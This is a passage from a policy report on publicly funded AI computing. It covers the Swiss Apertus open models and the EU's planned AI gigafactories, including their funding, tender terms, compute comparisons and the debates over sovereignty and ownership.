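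The choice of data probably held Apertus back too, though it is unclear by how much. The team left out any website that had told AI companies not to collect its pages, even if the pages dated from before the ban. This removed only about 8% of the main English collection and 4% of the multilingual one, but the loss could matter disproportionately if newspapers and other careful publishers were the most likely to refuse. Spreading the training over so many languages also left less of it for English, the language of the tests developers usually use to compare models.

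The gap in mathematics and programming is partly due to later training, in which several competitors used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and the first Apertus models did not. In general knowledge, though, the larger Apertus model was 11 points behind Llama and 18 behind Qwen before later training began.

### The 2026 successor

The team released Apertus 1.5 in October 2026, in the same two sizes as before. They continued training the earlier models instead of starting again. The new models can also process images and sound, and work through a problem step by step before answering.

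The 70-billion-parameter model trained on about 2 trillion more tokens, an increase of only 13%. Before any later training, its score on a programming test rose from 55.9% to 84.6%, and on school maths from 54.0% to 70.7%. Its average on general language tests rose by less than two points. Extra computing would probably have produced more even gains, so different data and a better training method are likelier explanations. This suggests that the first model could have performed much better.

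Competing models had also improved. On a set of reasoning, maths and programming tests, the larger Apertus 1.5 base model averaged 58.3%. OLMo 3 averaged 67.5% with 32 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 averaged 82.8% with only 27 billion.

Xu and colleagues report one comparison with a closed model, on 911 very hard translations. The smaller Apertus 1.5 did better than Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google Translate, but it scored just 1.32%, or about 12 translations, so a handful of texts could have reversed the order. The larger Apertus 1.5 scored about six. Translation from German into Sursilvan, a variety of Switzerland's smallest national language, Romansh, is a better sign of what a national project can add. Bilingual judges gave the smaller model 77 out of 100, while EuroLLM, a European model with nearly three times as many parameters, got less than 4.

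CSCS allocated 9 million chip-hours during the project, of which the recorded pretraining runs used about 2 million. At companies, too, final runs account for a small part of research computing. Only six of the 17 members of the first core team were also in the second, although some others still contributed. Some of this turnover is normal, because university projects rely heavily on students and researchers with short contracts, but much of what people learn on one model may be lost before the next.

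### What the team published

The Apertus team released the finished models, copies saved during training, the training code, the tests and the tools for rebuilding the training data. Anyone can use them commercially, but users of version 1.5 must first agree to an acceptable use policy.

Researchers can therefore study Apertus in ways that a model released only as weights doesn't allow. They can search its training data, change the data and retrain the model, or check copies saved during training to find when an unsafe behaviour first appeared. One group tried to detect false statements from the model's internal activity with a method that had worked on Llama, but it failed on Apertus. The group found that some internal values grew about a hundredfold towards the later layers, and this finding influenced the training of version 1.5.

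### JUPITER and the American partnerships

JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in Germany, has about 24,000 GH200 chips, more than twice as many as Alps. EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, owns it and split the cost roughly equally with Germany. Each allocates part of the machine's time, mainly to researchers who apply. At 40% utilisation, JUPITER could complete the reference run in about four months, or five at the 32% achieved in training Apertus. EuroHPC and Germany would first have to agree to turn away nearly all other users.

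JUPITER came fifth in the November 2026 TOP500 supercomputer ranking, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). The ranking uses a test of scientific calculation, and companies rarely enter their AI clusters, so JUPITER ranks much lower among AI machines.

The US Department of Energy, which owns El Capitan, has chosen to share its next AI machines with companies. In October 2025 it announced two systems with Nvidia and Oracle at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. The larger, Solstice, was to have 100,000 Blackwell chips, enough to finish the reference run in about 12 days. The department also announced a $1 billion partnership with the chip company AMD for two machines at Oak Ridge. An official told Reuters that under this partnership the companies would provide the machines and capital, the department would host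 the machines, and both sides would share the computing power.

Such a partnership can give government scientists a far bigger machine than their budget would buy, but it is only partly public. If companies pay for most of the chips, they will expect a large share of the computing time. The department then can't promise a research team the whole machine without the companies' consent, whereas CSCS could favour Apertus without any company's permission.

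### Should public machines train open models?

*If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) argues that open AI can't rely on companies, which can stop releasing models or tighten their licences at any time. It calls for governments to pay to train and run open models. It cites influential work that volunteers and non-profits have already done on public machines. They used the French supercomputer Jean Zay to train BLOOM, an early open language model, and German and Italian machines to train OpenCLIP, which connects images with text.

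An AI system can have an open licence and still be out of reach because the computing power and expertise to run it are elsewhere, according to the foreword to Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues' *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026). At full precision, the larger Apertus model takes up about 150 gigabytes, so it needs at least two H100 GPUs. A university can provide these, but many schools and small charities can't.

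Tan and colleagues also concede that European countries divided their limited public computing among models for individual languages, and that none of these projects had enough for a frontier model. Putting all of it into one model would help, though JUPITER's size suggests that Europe would still be well behind the largest companies.

Critics of public machines say that governments buy too slowly. EuroHPC chose Jülich as the site for JUPITER in June 2022, signed the main contract in October 2023 and opened the machine in September 2025. By then companies were already installing Blackwell chips, which are faster than JUPITER's. Two years from contract to opening is normal for a large new data centre, though xAI built Colossus much faster. The 16 months between choosing the site and signing the contract are harder to defend. EuroHPC's next machine of this class, Alice Recoque in France, is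 due in 2027.

Public owners also keep their chips for longer than frontier AI companies do. Alps had no major changes between the two Apertus models, while OpenAI moved to a training run on more than 100,000 Blackwell chips. All the GH200 chips in Alps have about 4% of that cluster's computing power. A government could replace its chips every two years, but it would have to find the money each time without the revenue that pays for a company's upgrades. It could also rent newer chips from a private owner, as the EU now plans to do.

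Old chips are a smaller handicap than these comparisons suggest for open models of the size Switzerland has trained. The 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus 1.5 used 2,048 chips, less than a fifth of those in Alps. CSCS could have given the team more of the machine before buying faster chips. The first model's results suggest that the team would have gained most by spending the extra computing time on experiments.

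## The EU's AI gigafactories: public money buying time on private clusters

The European Union plans to buy computing time on large AI clusters that groups of companies will build and run. On 30 July 2026 EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, invited bids for up to seven such sites, which the EU calls AI gigafactories. Each winning consortium would raise most of the money itself and sell most of the computing time commercially. EuroHPC and 18 member states would commit in advance to buying a share of the computing time. Bidding was still open in early December, so no consortium had won a contract.

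### Europe's smaller AI factories

The EU already has 19 "AI factories", which help researchers and companies use its public supercomputers. They are in 16 countries, have 13 smaller outposts called antennas and represent an investment of €2.6 billion, according to the slides for EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026). They help start-ups and small companies for free. The most powerful AI factory is built around JUPITER, which has about 24,000 H100e.

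A gigafactory must have at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the best AI factory. The best AI factory has 24,000, so the requirement works out to 72,000 to 96,000, which probably explains the minimum sizes of 75,000 and 100,000 H100e in EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026). The EU based the size of the new sites on its own largest machine rather than on OpenAI's or Google's clusters.

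The plan has grown but is late. In December 2025, the EU wanted five gigafactories and expected to invite bids in January or February 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Commission joins forces with EIB to make first artificial intelligence ‘gigafactories’ reality*.

### Two sizes and two phases

Bidders can propose a medium site (Lot 1 of the tender) or a large one (Lot 2). Either would open at a fraction of its final size. The times for the reference run assume that the run uses the whole site at 40% utilisation.

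| | Medium site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| Projects planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum size at opening | 25,000 H100e | 40,000 H100e |
| Minimum size after expansion | 75,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e |
| EU money for the opening phase, per project | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money for the expansion, per project | Up to €400 million, not yet budgeted | Up to €800 million, not yet budgeted |
| Reference run at opening | 116 days | 72 days |
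| Reference run after expansion | 39 days | 29 days |

Member states must at least match the EU's money in both phases. A consortium must open its site within 18 months of signing its contract. Once the EU has found the money for the expansion, the consortium has another 12 months to finish it.

Some press reports gave higher chip counts. Stan (2026) wrote in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that each site would house at least 100,000 cutting-edge chips. Under the tender, that minimum applies only to the three large projects after they expand. It is also measured in H100 equivalents, so 40,000 Blackwell chips would meet it by Epoch AI's conversion.

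Some sites may be well above the minimum. A large project normally needs 150 megawatts for its computing equipment by the end of the expansion, enough to run about 72,000 Blackwells, or 180,000 H100e, by Epoch AI's figures. But it may split its chips between several sites, as long as one has at least 75,000 H100e. A developer who needs a single cluster could then be limited to 75,000 H100e.

### €30 billion announced, €1 billion committed

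The EU's headline figure for the programme is €30 billion. About €20 billion of this is private investment that the EU hopes to attract. The other €10 billion is public money, half from the EU and half from member states. But €4 billion of the EU's half would come from its budget for 2028–2034, which the member states have yet to agree. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) pointed out on the day of the launch that the only firm EU commitment was around €1 billion. (Open Future is a European think tank on digital policy.)

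Member states have to match that €1 billion, and in November some were still arranging to do so. In a notice on its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), EuroHPC JU gave this as its reason for postponing the deadline for medium sites.

EU payments also can't exceed 17% of what a consortium spends on computing equipment. To receive the full €1 billion available for a large site, a consortium would have to spend about €5.9 billion on equipment. At the Colossus price of $35,000 per chip, the minimum of 100,000 H100e would cost about €3.1 billion, using the exchange rate in BNN Bloomberg's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026). A consortium that built the minimum would therefore get roughly half of the €1 billion.

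National budgets could limit the programme further. By October, Spain and Portugal had pledged €200 million for the opening phase of a joint site, and Spain another €50 million for its expansion, according to Economía Digital's *España y Portugal, sin acuerdo para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026). The €200 million is what a large site needs to get the EU's full opening payment. But under the matching rule, the €50 million would bring in only €50 million of a possible €800 million from the EU for the expansion. Countries can still raise their pledges for the expansion.

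### Payment after delivery

EU law allowed governments either to help pay for the computing equipment or to guarantee that they would buy time on it. EuroHPC chose the purchase guarantee, as Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains. The public buyers will pay in instalments over five years, at a price agreed in advance. Payments start only when the site has passed a technical audit and is ready to operate.

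The tender calls the public buyers a "strategic anchor customer" because the builder can borrow against their promise to pay, as with Anthropic's contracts.

The promised public money is small compared with the cost, though. EuroHPC estimates that each gigafactory needs at least €4–5 billion. The opening phase provides €200 million of public money for a medium site and €400 million for a large one, which is between 4% and 10% of that estimate. The consortium must persuade lenders that private customers will pay for nearly all the rest.

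### Deadlines and likely bidders

EuroHPC originally set a bid deadline of 12 November 2026. In October it moved the deadline to 3 December, after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because companies rarely submit such complicated bids three weeks early. On 5 November EuroHPC gave bidders for medium sites until 4 February 2027.

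The deadline for large sites then moved again, to 30 December, according to a Europa Press story in El Derecho, *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026). Its unnamed sources said bidders needed more time to prepare. The Commission still intends to choose the winners in early 2027 and start construction that year, which leaves very little time to assess the bids for medium sites.

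At least two consortia have made their plans public. The Spanish one wants to build its gigafactory at Móra la Nova in Catalonia. Its members are the Spanish and Catalan governments, Banco Santander, the construction company ACS, the telecoms company Telefónica and the technology start-up Multiverse Computing. Revista Ejecutivos' *Telefónica, ACS y Santander controlarán el 47 % de la gigafactoría* (2026) reports that Telefónica, ACS and Santander will together own 47%. In November the Catalan government approved the sale of more than 132,000 square metres of land for the project, according to Segre's *Aprovada la venda del sòl per a la gigafactoria d’IA* (2026).

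The other consortium is preparing a Nordic-Baltic bid. Its members are Nokia, the telecoms company Telia, the cloud companies Nscale and Verda, and the energy storage manufacturer Skeleton (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*).

Bidders can qualify with experience of much smaller sites. EuroHPC's preliminary criteria, presented in June, required a consortium to have built and operated an AI site of at least 5 megawatts in the past three years. That is enough power for about 3,400 H100s, less than a twentieth of a medium gigafactory. The consortium also needed an average turnover above €200 million a year, which a start-up could meet only with larger partners. A stricter test of experience might have left few European companies able to bid.

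### Who gets the public hours

Each member state will decide how to allocate the time it buys, according to a Q&A that EuroHPC JU published before the call. EuroHPC will provide access to the EU's share. The intended users are researchers, public bodies and businesses, especially start-ups and other small companies, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). They must be resident in one of EuroHPC's participating countries. Countries that don't host a gigafactory can also buy time on one.

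In the first contracts, 50% of the public time at medium sites and 40% at large ones is for ready-made services, such as a model that another developer has already trained. These suit a town council or a small company with no AI engineers. The rest is for people who train or adapt models themselves, either in a managed software environment or directly on the chips.

Bidders will propose their own prices, but at the long-contract price of $2 per H100-hour, the €400 million for a large site's opening phase would pay for about 228 million chip-hours over five years, or 13% of the site's initial capacity. The 60% of those hours available for training would be enough for two reference runs. At a medium site, €200 million would buy about 10% of capacity, and the half available for training would fall just short of one run.

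Managed services usually cost more than bare chips, so the public buyers may get less than this, but EuroHPC expects a generous discount for buying so much in advance. At $2 an hour, the €2 billion for all seven opening phases would rent about 26,000 H100s for five years, slightly more than the capacity of JUPITER.

A team that wanted to train a large model would also need its hours all at once. For exceptionally heavy jobs, the consortium must provide the chips in a single block only "on a best-efforts basis" and if both sides agree. The reference run would take 72 days at a new large site only if every other customer stopped work. CSCS could take chips from other scientists when Apertus had a deadline, but a gigafactory operator would have to interrupt customers who pay for most of the site and whose contracts may forbid it.

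### Who can buy the rest

The consortium can sell the remaining capacity to companies from around the world. The tender specifically allows hyperscalers and neoclouds to become anchor customers. They could lease a large part of a site and sell their own services on it.

The core of every gigafactory has to meet strict sovereignty conditions. A company under European control must lead the consortium, staff inside the EU must run the critical systems, and the operating data must stay out of reach of foreign governments. But services that a hyperscaler sells from its part of the site may be exempt. A French hospital could therefore use a European gigafactory through an American cloud company, with much the same legal exposure as it has today.

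Public authorities would still have some control over who uses the site. The operator must screen all users, including a hyperscaler's own customers. A board representing the Commission and the funding countries must approve in advance any access agreement with a non-European organisation that could threaten the EU's security or strategic interests. It must also approve major changes in ownership. In June, EuroHPC proposed admitting only users from "like-minded countries", but the final tender allows users from anywhere, subject to screening.

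If the chips are American, the US remote access rule of November 2026 would also apply. The site could lose its supply of new chips if it served a large Chinese customer without a US licence, even if the European board had approved that customer.

### How the sites compare with leading developers

Once expanded, a large gigafactory of the minimum size could complete the reference run in a month, but it would need nine months to match GPT-6 Astra's training run. OpenAI used a cluster with at least two and a half times as much computing power for that run.

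Once expanded, the seven sites would have at least 600,000 H100e in total. OpenAI was using nearly three times as much at the end of 2025. Under its June 2026 terms, Anthropic's lease from SpaceX covered about 560,000 H100e, slightly less than the whole European programme.

The sites will be even smaller relative to private clusters by the time they open, probably in late 2028. If OpenAI's capacity doubled every year, which would be slow by recent standards, the company would have about 14 million H100e at the end of 2028. The seven gigafactories would open with a total of 220,000, less than 2% of that.

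The sites are more useful than this comparison suggests, because a final training run needs only one cluster. In a few weeks, a gigafactory could train a model the size of most of Anthropic's 2026 releases. But if final runs use a tenth of a developer's research computing, as at OpenAI in 2024, a developer doing one reference run a year would need about 80% of a large expanded site all year. The public share is far too small for this, so the developer would have to be one of the site's main commercial customers.

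### Should governments pay for clusters this large?

Supporters say Europe needs its own clusters to avoid depending on foreign companies. *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*, on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, says the programme will let Europe develop advanced AI on its own infrastructure, in line with EU rules and values. A European operator would give users some protection, since an American cloud company could no longer cut off a European developer or put its own models first. But this protection covers only the part of a gigafactory that hyperscalers don't lease.

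The case for wider access is stronger. Most universities and start-ups can't sign the long contracts that reserve large blocks of chips. Governments can sign five-year contracts on behalf of thousands of small users and divide the computing time among them, as EuroHPC proposes. A start-up would still get only a small share, but it wouldn't need to convince a lender that it will still be in business in 2032.

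Critics doubt that Europe has enough users for clusters of this size. Bidders must show customer interest, for example with letters of intent, but the customers needn't be European. Open Future infers that European demand alone may be too weak at first to make the sites profitable. It notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google already lease much of the new data centre space in Europe because contracts with them let builders recover their money faster. A gigafactory is therefore likely to need these companies as customers to be viable, even though it was supposed to reduce their dominance.

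The 2026 shortage suggests that a finished gigafactory would find tenants of some kind. That eases the worry about empty buildings but raises doubts about the need for public money. If hyperscalers are willing to lease most of a site for years, banks will probably lend against their contracts, and the site might go ahead without EU support. A consortium that can't attract such tenants needs the public guarantee most and is also the most likely to fail.

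Open Future also argues that building ahead of demand steers European AI towards methods that need huge clusters, although other kinds of AI might suit Europe better. The risk is real, but the firm commitment of €1 billion limits how much the EU can lose before it decides on the expansion. Ramon López de Mántaras, who founded an AI institute at Spain's national research council, questions whether such sites are viable. In Castaño's (2026) interview, *Ramon López de Mántaras, experto en Inteligencia Artificial*, he compared a gigafactory to a petrochemical plant rather than a car factory.

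The gigafactories reduce Europe's dependence on American clouds more than its dependence on American hardware. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the consortia, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe’s computing capacity*. The tender asks for European software within four years of opening, but it only encourages European chips, and only from the expansion onwards. A US government that wanted to pressure Europe could not easily take back chips already in Catalonia, but it could block the next generation, and a site without new chips would fall behind within a few years.

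Another complaint is that the money will subsidise large companies, including three of Spain's biggest, Telefónica, ACS and the bank Santander. But EuroHPC is buying a service, so the companies receive a subsidy only if the price is too high or the hours go unused. Unused hours are a serious possibility, because GPUs have sat idle at American universities and most European countries have never had to distribute this much computing.

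Governments could buy their own cluster instead. €2 billion would pay for about 45,000 H100e at Colossus prices for hardware and the industry norm for buildings, before electricity and staff. A single public cluster of that size could complete the reference run in 64 days, whenever its owners chose, without a commercial operator's permission. So far, the EU programme has not been faster than buying a cluster, though buying time from companies should be. The programme began in early 2025, and a consortium that signs its contract in mid-2027 may open its gigafactory as late as the end of 2028.

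Europe also has none of the five developers with the most computing. Mistral, in France, is the best-known candidate to use a gigafactory for large training runs. The main disagreement is over whether more clusters would produce more such developers. OpenAI and Anthropic grew using rented chips, but they also had investors willing to cover their losses. The Apertus team lacked time for experiments more than it lacked chips. Cheap computing would help a European company that already had researchers and money, but it would do little to make up for a lack of either.

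### The dispute over ownership

European AI companies wanted stricter rules on who could take part. In a March 2026 letter for the European AI Forum, an alliance of national AI associations, Germany's KI Bundesverband (2026) asked EuroHPC to assess whether a consortium would be structurally dependent on non-European hyperscalers. It also asked EuroHPC to reject any consortium that such companies dominated or controlled, and to give European users priority.

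The tender partly addresses this by requiring a European-controlled company to lead the consortium, but companies from any OECD country, including the United States, can still join. EuroHPC also expects bidders to broaden their European customer base over time, but they may start with a few large customers from elsewhere.

The forum's demand on ownership would not stop a hyperscaler from gaining influence by leasing capacity, which is the main way it could do so. An American company that owned no shares in a gigafactory could lease 80% of its chips for five years. It would then control most of the site's use, and the consortium could hardly afford to lose it as a customer. Limiting how much capacity any one customer may lease would address this more directly, but it would also make the site harder to finance.

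### Joint clusters

The EU could get a much larger cluster by building one site instead of seven. A single site with all 600,000 H100e could complete a training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's in about 45 days. The funding rules make this difficult, since each government supports a site on its own territory and few would pay hundreds of millions of euros for a cluster in another country. EuroHPC allows projects that span several countries, but these projects divide the chips among the countries.

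In a 2024 paper, Belfield proposes a larger joint project in which the United States, allied countries and companies would carry out frontier training runs together. Belfield argues that it could be more legitimate, secure and safe than projects led by large technology companies or individual states, and less open to misuse. It would give Europe a share in a frontier cluster much sooner than the gigafactories could.

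Such a project would do little for independence, because the United States would lead it and American companies would supply most of the chips and expertise. The allies would have some bargaining power, since the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. But American companies can already build the largest clusters without European money, so they have little reason to share control of one. Before paying for a share, European governments would need a binding agreement on how to divide computing time when two partners want the whole cluster at once, and on whether the United States could shut a partner out.
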